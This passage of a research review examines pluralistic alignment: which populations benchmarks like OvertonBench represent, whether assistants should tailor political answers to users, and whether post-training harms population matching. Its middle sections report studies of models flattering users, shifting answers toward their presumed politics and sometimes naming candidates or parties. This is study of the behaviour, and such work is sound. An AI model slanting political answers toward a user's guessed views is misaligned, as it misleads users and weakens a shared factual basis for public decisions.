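Researchers have so far looked much more closely at whose views count for some targets than for others. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works for their October 2026 survey, and 29 of them stated both a target and a human reference group clearly enough to classify. Some fit more than one category, so the 29 papers produce 38 entries.

| Target | General population | Country or region | Group within a population |
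|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerability | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Population matching | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Someone may have compared Overton windows between countries or groups despite the zeros for Overton pluralism, because Wu and Bodhwani used strict criteria and nobody independently repeated their classification. They also call Yang and colleagues' study of creative tasks, one of the four entries in the top row, borderline.

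The general population in the top row is often narrower than it sounds. For example, PluralEval relies on crowd discussions. Only OvertonBench, which Fu and colleagues also used, built its window from a sample that matched a country's population. That country was the United States, so the best coverage scores on contested questions measure coverage of American views.

OvertonBench's 45 questions on values and daily life came from a dataset that people in many countries helped write, but the viewpoints on them came only from English-speaking participants in the United States. Participants in India or Sweden might have given a different set of views on whether children should look after their elderly parents. A model could therefore cover every view the American participants gave and still omit one that is common in India or Sweden.

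To fill the gap, Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested questions. Each group would suggest viewpoints and then say which ones, including those from other groups, it considers relevant or defensible. Evaluators could calculate coverage and validity for each group and see where the groups' windows overlap. A model would get no credit for attributing a stereotypical view to a group unless members of that group supported it. Some questions should be ones the groups agree on, to catch models that invent differences.

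Sample size is the main obstacle. If a share *p* of a group holds a view, the probability that a random sample of *n* members includes nobody who holds it is

(1 − p)^n

OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question, so the probability of missing a view with 5% support is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample has about six participants per question. The probability of missing a view held by 5% of that group is then 74%, and for a view held by 20% of the group it is 26%.

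Finding one person who holds a view isn't enough to judge whether a reply represents it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least five people who hold a view with 5% support, a study needs about 180 participants from each group for every question. With 60 questions, five groups and three questions per participant, this comes to

60 × 5 × 180 / 3 = 18,000

participants, about 15 times as many as OvertonBench recruited. Statistical methods can reduce the number by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the average of all groups. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if researchers state their assumptions, but it can also hide the differences that the study is looking for. A study with only ten questions would need 3,000 participants. That would be too few questions to rank models reliably, but enough to find out whether the windows of different groups differ much on those questions.

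## Whether the answer should depend on who is asking

Even if everyone agreed on which positions are reasonable, the developer would still have to decide whether an assistant should give different users the same answer. For example, someone who cycles everywhere and a neighbour who uses a wheelchair and relies on lifts from friends might both ask whether their city should expand its car-free streets.

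People who favour tailoring argue that advice should serve the person who asked for it. A reply that weighs clean air against access as the average resident would may suit neither neighbour. An assistant that remembers its user's wheelchair also spares her from explaining her situation every time. If everyone gets the same reply, the developer still has to choose what to emphasise. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark for personalization, scores answers by how well they are tailored. Each multiple-choice question has four reasonable answers, but only the one that fits what the user revealed earlier counts as correct. Applied to a political question, this standard would mark three reasonable answers as wrong.

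The argument for a common source is that residents have to decide about the streets together, which is harder if each has heard a different account. When everyone gets the same reply, a reader who notices an omission can point it out to the others. Newspapers have always divided the public too, but their readers usually know a paper's politics and can buy a different one. The reader of a private reply has no other version to compare it with and may not suspect a slant. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews in which all twenty participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

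That trust could also make people more open to opposing views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that people resist such views less when they come from a chatbot, though it also warns that small choices of emphasis can add up to considerable influence.

Each side relies on an assumption that researchers can test. Tailoring answers to the user helps only if the assistant adapts to what the user really thinks, and giving everyone the same answer helps only if that answer isn't slanted.

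### Three ways an assistant learns what a user thinks

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three situations as one:

- *The user asks for a perspective.* She writes, "Make the case for putting access first."
- *The user reveals a view in passing.* She writes, "I'm sick of these closures. Should the city close more streets?"
- *The system infers a view.* She asks only whether the city should close more streets, and the assistant draws on conversations from months ago.

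She controls the first kind of adaptation and can at least guess what caused the second, but she may never learn that the third happened.

Researchers often combine these cases. *Framing the Narrative* notes that some studies treat a model's adaptation to its user as steerability and others as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) discusses ChatGPT's memory together with its custom instructions, although custom instructions are closer to a request because the user writes them.

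The five targets call for different behaviour in each case.

| Target | User asks for a perspective | User reveals a view | System infers a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Doesn't apply, because she wants one view | All reasonable answers | All reasonable answers |
| Steerability | That perspective, faithfully | Unclear | Unclear |
| Population matching | The shares in the group she names | The same shares as for anyone else | The same shares as for anyone else |
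| Maximum equal approval | Doesn't apply, because it governs defaults | The reply both sides approve of most equally | The same reply as for anyone else |
| Even-handedness | Equal help for the opposite request | Equal treatment of someone with the opposite view | Equal treatment of someone with the opposite view |

The definition of steerability requires a reply to fit an attribute *a* but doesn't specify who supplies *a*. If only the user can supply it, steerability doesn't apply to views the system infers. If the system can supply it too, as when Ziems and colleagues count personalization as steerability, then steerability calls for adapting the reply to a guess about the user.

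A paired-prompt test of even-handedness can miss flattery, because an assistant that told both cyclists and drivers they were right would be treating them alike. OpenAI's measure of user escalation is better suited to catching this.

Adapting to a user's circumstances is easier to defend than adapting to her presumed opinions. Step-free routes and exemptions are relevant to a woman who uses a wheelchair, and an assistant can cover them without leaving out the case for more closures. But it can't tell from the wheelchair which policy she supports. If it thinks it knows, it can ask whether she wants an answer from that perspective, so that it acts on her request rather than its own inference.

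### How models react to labels and opinions

Models often adapt their answers to the user without being asked. In an MIT study of the 2024 US election, answers shifted to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

A user's political label and stated opinion can affect the same model very differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. Each item came alone, with a description of the user's political type (such as "Committed Conservatives"), with a first-person opinion, or with both. Three model graders scored the replies from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

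All 13 models moved towards the politics the label implied. The gap between replies to right-leaning and left-leaning labels was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3. When users stated opinions instead, Llama's gap was 10.3 points, while Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the user's politics, leaning left when the user leaned right. Across the models, susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would not show how strongly Kimi responds to labels.

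When a user's political label conflicted with the opinion she expressed, the models sometimes followed the label. If a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS still moved about seven points to the right. Tailoring fails by its own standard here, because the models responded to a stereotype of the user instead of what she had said.

A label also produced obvious bias less often than an opinion did. The graders found that replies omitted one side's facts or arguments in 9% of cases with no signal, 20% with a label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both.

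The prompts may have encouraged the models to adapt. All of them requested an opinion, and those with a label stated that the analysis was for a user with that background. The description also covered the group's politics, so the models had less to infer than they would from a postcode or a job. The graders' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 replies with both signals. The study is good evidence that labels and opinions need separate tests, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary conversation would change a reply.

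### ChatGPT's memory in the 2026 midterms

Real accounts contain months of conversation instead of a label. Just before the US midterm elections, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how much this matters. The center's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

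Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers never shared with ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension then sent the same kinds of questions through each participant's account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate would suit a voter most worried about the cost of living.

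The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With the memory setting hidden, two model graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side).

ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. The repeated questions made it possible to subtract this variation:

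effect of memory = average difference between on and off − average difference between off and off

The result was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows that memory changed the answers, but not in which direction. In a separate comparison, memory moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The answers differed mainly in emphasis, with no substantial difference in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

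These effects are small. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, so if memory shifts answers equally in opposite directions for each party's supporters, a typical Democrat's answer and a typical Republican's would differ by less than 0.2 points. The graders placed answers to a set of news questions about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side on average. If the graders have a political skew, it would distort that average more than it distorts the measured effect of memory, because most of the skew cancels out when the same graders compare two answers to the same question.

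The effect on some users may be larger than the average. When participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for only 41% of them. If the whole shift came from those users, their average shift would be about 0.24 standard deviations. The comparison may also understate personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

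CITP repeated the audit from November 11 to 14 with 167 users in the same states. CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a memory effect of 0.16 standard deviations (p < 0.001) and a lean towards the user's party of 0.08 (p = 0.07). The lean is close to the first result but too uncertain to confirm it independently.

The largest change was that ChatGPT now named a candidate, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers when asked whom the user should have voted for. Half of these answers came with memory on and half with it off, so turning memory off would not have protected users from a partisan recommendation. CITP can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused the change.

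The audit covers one product, five states and two short periods, and it measures answers, not their effect on votes. But it is better evidence about inferred views than tests with invented users. An informal Israeli test found a much larger effect of chat history, but it did not separate inferences about users from users' requests for tailored answers. According to ynet's *אפילו הצ'אט מתחנף אליי בשביל הצבעה*, four chatbots named a party in 3 of 40 conversations from new accounts and 28 of 40 from accounts with a history. The reporter's own ChatGPT account refused until she asked for a tailored answer by telling it to use what it knew about her. ChatGPT recommended a centrist alliance to another user, who votes for the far-right politician Itamar Ben Gvir.

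### Personalization in advice and in debate

Giving a model more information about a user doesn't always make it more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates how warmly a model treats the user from how readily it disagrees with her. Nine models answered questions with and without a description of an invented user, and a model grader compared the two replies, so a score of 50% means personalization made no difference.

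| Setting | What the grader compared | Personalized reply rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

When giving advice, the models used the description to question how the user saw her problem. In a debate they became more accommodating. On questions with factual answers, personalization did not consistently make them more likely to give in.

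Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position. When the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, the odds that the defender would abandon its position rose by a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.87). The extra pressure therefore came from the opponent's arguments rather than from stored information about the user.

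The descriptions covered age, gender, education, personality and similar traits, but not politics, so the models weren't matching a known political view. According to the abstract, demographic information alone doesn't explain the effects. Yet in a follow-up test of one model's reactions to disagreement, demographic information alone made it more open in 83.5% of comparisons, almost as often as full profiles (84.5%). Text with no personal relevance had no effect.

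Openness isn't always a fault either, since a model should sometimes concede a point about car-free streets. The results suggest that it matters whether a political question asks for advice ("Which policy suits me?") or starts a debate ("Surely these closures are a disaster?"). Nobody knows whether the difference between advice and debate holds for political questions from real users.

### What one-sided answers do to users

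The case for a common source assumes that slanted replies affect what people think. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 299 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and none were told about the bias.

In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, one usually supported by conservatives (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve) and one by liberals (such as multifamily housing). They then asked the model about each topic and answered again. The table compares the biased models' effects on opinions with the neutral model's. The numbers are log-odds, so 1.44 means the odds of a larger shift to the right were e^1.44 = 4.2 times as high as with the neutral model.

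| Participants | Model's bias | Conservative topic | Liberal topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Democrats | Conservative | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 (not significant) | 1.42 |

People moved towards the model even when it opposed their party, so a slanted model that many people use could shift a whole public in one direction. The first and last rows are closer to political tailoring, because the model shares the participant's politics. There, the model made people more hostile to the other side's idea but not significantly more favourable to their own side's. Fisher, Feng and colleagues think that people already near the end of the scale had little room to move.

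In the second task, participants divided a city's budget and discussed their plan with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Noticing the bias did not protect participants from its influence, though people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), however, found that a model persuades less when people see it as politically biased. That experiment is better evidence on how perceived bias affects persuasion because it randomised the suggestion of bias, but it tested a model correcting misconceptions. If one party comes to see a common source as partisan, that source will be less able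 to correct the party's errors.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues told an old model to take a side and measured opinions straight after the conversation. Ordinary assistants are less one-sided, and their effect can be the opposite of what people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 tasks, including investing, giving money away and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either after talking to a chatbot or without talking to one.

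The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them apart compared with no chatbot. This is probably because even a flattering reply contains information the user hadn't considered.

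This is the best evidence that agreeable assistants don't necessarily divide people, but only some of the tasks were political. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues of four polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes and deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts made people surer they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more likely to return to the chatbot. That experiment compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, so it doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

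An assistant could also deliberately defy a user's expectations of her own party or the other. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that either took the role of a member of the participant's own party and disagreed with her, or took the role of a member of the other party and agreed with her. It found that these conversations reduced polarization. The chatbot has to know the user's party to do this, so an assistant can tailor its answers to a user without agreeing with her.

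### Studies that could settle the dispute

No experiment has followed people for months while they got either tailored political answers or the same ones as everyone else. The closest study is a five-day trial by Google DeepMind. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one given their answers to a long survey, or one given no information about them. The 992 people who finished talked to their chatbot about relationships every day.

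As the days passed, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, by about the same amount. Without the group that got no personalization, the researchers might have credited these changes to personalization. After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, including those whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The instruction to personalize may have caused this, so a political trial should keep the instructions as similar as possible across groups.

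Such a trial could randomly assign users to one of three assistants for the months around an election. The first would give everyone the same answers, the second would tailor its answers using its memory of each user, and the third would give everyone the same answers unless a user asked for a particular perspective. The third is needed because comparing the first two can't separate the benefits of tailoring from the harms of doing it unasked. Researchers would measure whether supporters of different parties still agreed on basic facts, whether they could explain each other's positions, how their opinions changed and whether they kept using the assistant.

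If the parties' supporters came to disagree more about facts only when memory shaped the answers, this would strongly favour a common source. If they didn't, and users made choices that better fitted their own priorities, the case for tailoring would be much stronger. One party's supporters might also stop using the common assistant, perhaps because they approve less of a balanced answer than of one that takes their side, and the parties would then no longer share a source.

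The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. Akbulut and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.30. Memory moved ChatGPT's answers by about 0.10, and its effect on users' opinions may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,400 people in each group, or 19,200 across three groups. Even a convincing finding of no effect would not settle the whole dispute, because a user can object to an assistant guessing her politics whether or not the guess changes her mind.

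## Whether one model can meet several targets

An assistant that gives everyone the same default answer and takes a side only on request has two targets, coverage and steerability. If a city council also uses it to predict how residents will answer a consultation, it has a third, population matching. Whether one model can meet all three depends on how the targets conflict. Two targets conflict logically if no reply could meet both. They conflict in training if a model could meet both, but training that improves one worsens the other. Better training can solve only the second kind.

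### Where the targets contradict each other

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a single model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions, and they give reasonable responses and population matching as their example. In the car-free streets case, a model that sets out all three positions in every reply never gives "expand broadly" as its only answer. Half the residents would, so the model can't match the city.

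The contradiction applies only to single replies. The definition of Overton pluralism also lets a set of replies cover the window together, and a model that matches the city will do this over enough replies. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, ten replies will include all three positions about 86% of the time. So the model can meet both targets for a researcher who collects many replies, but not for a resident who reads only one.

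A request can also indicate which target applies. The model can list every position when a resident asks what to think about the plan, argue for access when she asks for the case for it, and give one person's answer when a researcher asks it to play a randomly chosen resident. These outputs don't contradict each other because they answer different requests.

A contradiction remains when two targets apply to the same reply, as coverage and maximum equal approval do for the default response. Suppose a small but significant group of residents wants to ban private cars citywide, and mentioning this view makes both cyclists and drivers approve of a reply less. A reply that omits the view scores higher with both groups, so a reply that includes it isn't on the Pareto frontier. Overton pluralism still requires the reply to include the view, which maximum equal approval rules out. Training can't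 remove this conflict, so the developer has to decide which target takes priority.

### Coverage and perceived slant

Some evidence suggests a broader trade-off between covering many views and seeming neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared OvertonBench's coverage scores with the slant people perceived in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The two studies shared seven models and 15 political questions. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted towards the Democrats, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality.

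Seven models are too few to establish this. The usual test for a correlation *r* among *n* models uses

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) = −0.41 × √(5 / 0.83) ≈ −1.0

which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.36. If coverage and slant were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up in more than a third of such studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off and also with the opposite. Another statistic that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report, a Kendall correlation of −0.24, implies that the model with higher coverage looked more slanted in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and less slanted in the other eight. A study would need about 45 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.41.

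A later paper, *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), overstates the result by describing it as "proving" that pluralism is more than producing safe, centrist replies. That conclusion is correct, but it follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on the correlation.

Comparing models also can't show the effect of adding a view to a reply, because models differ in tone, length and much else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a reply with several views may look more biased when people compare it with another reply. A plausible reason is that including one group's view lowers another group's approval. Some participants in PARETO objected to hearing the other side at all. Yet approval there was more equal for the balanced response than for GPT's default, which doesn't fit a general trade-off between coverage and neutrality.

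OvertonBench may also report lower coverage when people simply approve of a reply less. It counts a group as covered only if the group's average rating of how well the reply represents them is at least 4 out of 5. Suppose a reply argues only for broad expansion, and supporters of expansion rate it 4.3 while the other two groups rate it 2. After the writer adds the other two positions, the three groups rate it 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7. Coverage falls from 1/3 to 0, even though the reply now contains every view. A better test would add one viewpoint at a time to the same reply, then ask people separately whether their view appears, whether they approve of the reply and whether it seems slanted.

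### How post-training narrows a model's answers

The evidence that post-training makes population matching worse is much stronger. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA and a personality questionnaire. After post-training, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The only exception among the three model families was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the researchers couldn't confirm that the base and post-trained models were a matched pair.

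The difference probably starts with what each stage of training rewards. A base model learns to predict text, with a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If residents' answers in the training text split 50/30/20, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the three answers those same probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward:

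average reward = Σ m(y | x) × r(y), summed over all answers *y*

Suppose the rewards equal the Borda scores in the car-free streets example, which were 0.575 for broad expansion, 0.65 for exemptions and 0.275 for no change. A model that matches the city earns

0.5 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.275 ≈ 0.54

and one that always recommends exemptions earns 0.65. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this narrowing but doesn't reward a match with any population.

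Narrower answers help when people agree. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues tested models on clear-cut moral choices, where the target was full agreement on one action, and on ambiguous ones, where the target was an even split. Post-trained models came closer to the target than base models on the clear-cut choices, but base models came closer on the ambiguous ones.

### Answering as the public and describing it

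A post-trained model may still have good information about a population whose answers it no longer reproduces. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of base and post-trained models. It used 59 questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey to compare the models with the American public and with six groups such as Democrats and Protestants.

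In the emulation test, a model answered each question 100 times in free text as one participant, and a model grader assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options. In the estimation test, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. A uniform guess scored 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
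|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models were much worse than a uniform guess at emulation, while the base models were about as good as one. The base models look better on Wasserstein distance, where they beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their errors mostly fell on neighbouring answers. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, which suggests stereotyping, while base models shrank them to about 70%.

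The prompts may explain part of the gap. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to give the response that a person with a certain attribute would give. Giving the most typical response every time is a sensible way to follow that instruction. For the general public, however, the post-trained models were asked for the full range of American opinion, and all three still did worse than their base versions.

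The post-trained models did better at estimation in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had the best result, 0.142. Post-training therefore hadn't removed the models' information about public opinion, though it had made that information harder to recover by sampling. An assistant can still list the positions on car-free streets and estimate how common each one is. The change mainly affects researchers who need simulated respondents.

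Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to write as a single character, the helpful assistant. A model asked to answer as a Democrat would then give the assistant's idea of a Democrat's answer. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that post-training makes all output less varied.

### Training for matching and steering together

A different kind of post-training can avoid much of the loss. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. They chose tasks that have many valid answers or involve uncertainty, including survey responses, individuals' ratings, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description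 or the questions.

This exercise trains matching and steering with the same penalty. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by giving each possible answer its true share. By the fifth, it has also seen the person's first four answers and does best by adjusting its prediction to fit her.

The researchers trained models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on data from sources they hadn't used in training. The table gives averages over the three families. The last column gives the results when training started from the ordinary post-trained model instead of the base model.

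| | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning | Spectrum Tuning after ordinary post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target shares | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Steering accuracy (Spectrum Tuning = 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Steering penalty (Spectrum Tuning = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Different valid outputs per 100, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |

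Ordinary post-training made matching worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. Across the same 21, Spectrum Tuning matched better than the base model in ten, about as well in ten and worse in one.

For steering, ordinary post-training mainly harmed the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Across all the tasks, it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven, but many of the losses were small. When models predicted a World Values Survey respondent's answers from her earlier ones, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. On the same test, the average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. An overconfident model is a poor basis for personalization because its confidence won't indicate when to ask the user what she thinks.

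The last column is the best evidence that the damage is reversible. Spectrum Tuning lowered the post-trained models' divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level that the base models reached. In another experiment, the researchers trained base models in the same format on about 3,900 sequences from tasks that mostly have one correct answer. Divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111, whereas the same amount of Spectrum Tuning data left it at 0.086. Single-answer data can therefore harm matching without any reinforcement learning, although this small amount caused only about a fifth of the loss seen in ordinary assistants.

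The study doesn't show that a good assistant can have all these abilities at once. Spectrum Tuning doesn't train models for conversation, and the tuned models generally did worse than ordinary post-trained ones on standard tests with a single correct answer. They also try to follow any description, so a developer would have to limit the perspectives that users may request. The last row of the table counts different valid outputs, which is related to coverage, but nobody asked people with opposing opinions whether a single reply included their view. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues think good chat replies and the other abilities may be "fundamentally in tension", in which case developers would need separate models.

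### Dividing the work among several models

Systems that combine models were an early attempt to meet several targets. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues connected a main model to six small community models, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or social media. Every community model comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

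- For coverage, it summarises all of them in one reply.
- For steerability, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on that.
- For population matching, it works out a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them according to each community's share of the population.

Suppose the comment from a cyclists' model leads to an 80% probability of yes and the one from a drivers' model leads to 30%. If 40% of residents are cyclists and the rest are drivers, the combined probability is

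0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

The table shows how well two models, both now generations old, did alone and with the communities. Steering accuracy is how often the model picked a demographic group's most common answer in OpinionQA. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and national answers in GlobalOpinionQA.

| Main model | Steering accuracy, alone | Steering accuracy, with communities | Distance, alone | Distance, with communities |
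|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 36.4% | 40.5% | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 13B, post-trained | 44.8% | 50.8% | 0.322 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT, base version | 39.1% | 47.4% | 0.360 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, post-trained | 53.1% | 56.4% | 0.435 | 0.316 |

The communities improved steering and population matching for every main model, but post-trained versions steered better, while base versions matched populations best once they had the communities' comments. Coverage also worked better with post-trained versions, because developers train assistants to do tasks like summarising comments. Getting the best results on all three targets would still have required two main models.

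Post-training improved steering in these tests but often harmed it in *Spectrum Tuning*, probably because these tests named the group in the prompt, which favors models that follow instructions well, while the tests in *Spectrum Tuning* required the model to learn a person's views from examples. Whether post-training helps steerability may therefore depend on how the user describes the perspective she wants.

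Adding community models didn't help with every target. When Feng and colleagues added models trained on the cultures of different continents, the share of relevant values that ChatGPT's replies mentioned rose from 29% to 38%, and its answers came closer to those of national populations. However, its steering towards American groups got worse. The main model's final replies also reflected only about half of the community models' comments.

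Later work has mostly developed parts of this approach. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses Modular Pluralism as a baseline for a role-based system. Fu and colleagues trained single models without the communities, but only for coverage.

There is better evidence that steering and matching can support each other. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes a system built on Spectrum Tuning that predicts how each annotator would rate an item, based on that person's earlier ratings. It then averages the predictions to estimate how the whole group's ratings divide:

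h(y | x, g) ≈ (1/n) × Σ pᵢ(y | x), summed over the *n* members of *g*

If the individual predictions are well calibrated, their average will be close to the group's true shares. In a competition with four datasets, the system placed first overall both at predicting individuals and at predicting the group. On one dataset, though, a rival made fewer than half as many errors about individuals. The method also needs earlier ratings from the people it represents, which a council may not have for its residents.

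### Whether the losses are inherent

Most of the losses seem to result from current training methods. Base models match populations better than the assistants made from them, and fairly brief training of a different kind restores the match. Post-trained models can still describe public opinion when asked for percentages. This suggests that turning a model into an assistant doesn't necessarily destroy the information that matching requires.

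It is still unclear whether a model can regain these abilities without losing what makes it a good assistant. *Spectrum Tuning* tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *Emulate or Estimate?* tested matched pairs of up to 32 billion, so the results may not hold for the largest models. If the tension is real, a company could still offer one product that sends each request to a suitable model, but the product would have to recognise which target the request calls for.

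Sorensen, Newman and colleagues propose testing the same model during and after each stage of post-training. If matching gets worse mainly during supervised training on example replies, the likelier cause is the single-answer data, and if it gets worse mainly during reinforcement learning, the likelier cause is the reward. These tests would show where matching gets worse, but not whether developers can avoid it.

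Researchers could test whether one model can meet several targets by training several assistants from one base model, replacing more of the ordinary post-training data with Spectrum Tuning data each time. Every prompt would make clear whether the user wants all reasonable views, one perspective or a simulated respondent. People would rate the assistants' ordinary replies and their coverage of reasonable views, and researchers would score steering and matching against survey answers. They would also train a specialist model for each target as a comparison. If one mixture did about as well as every specialist and remained as good an assistant as the ordinary version, the losses would clearly be a product of current training. If every mixture improved on one target only by getting worse on another, and larger models showed the same pattern, the case for separate models would be strong. Only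 the developers of the largest models could run the experiment on them, because they don't release the base versions.
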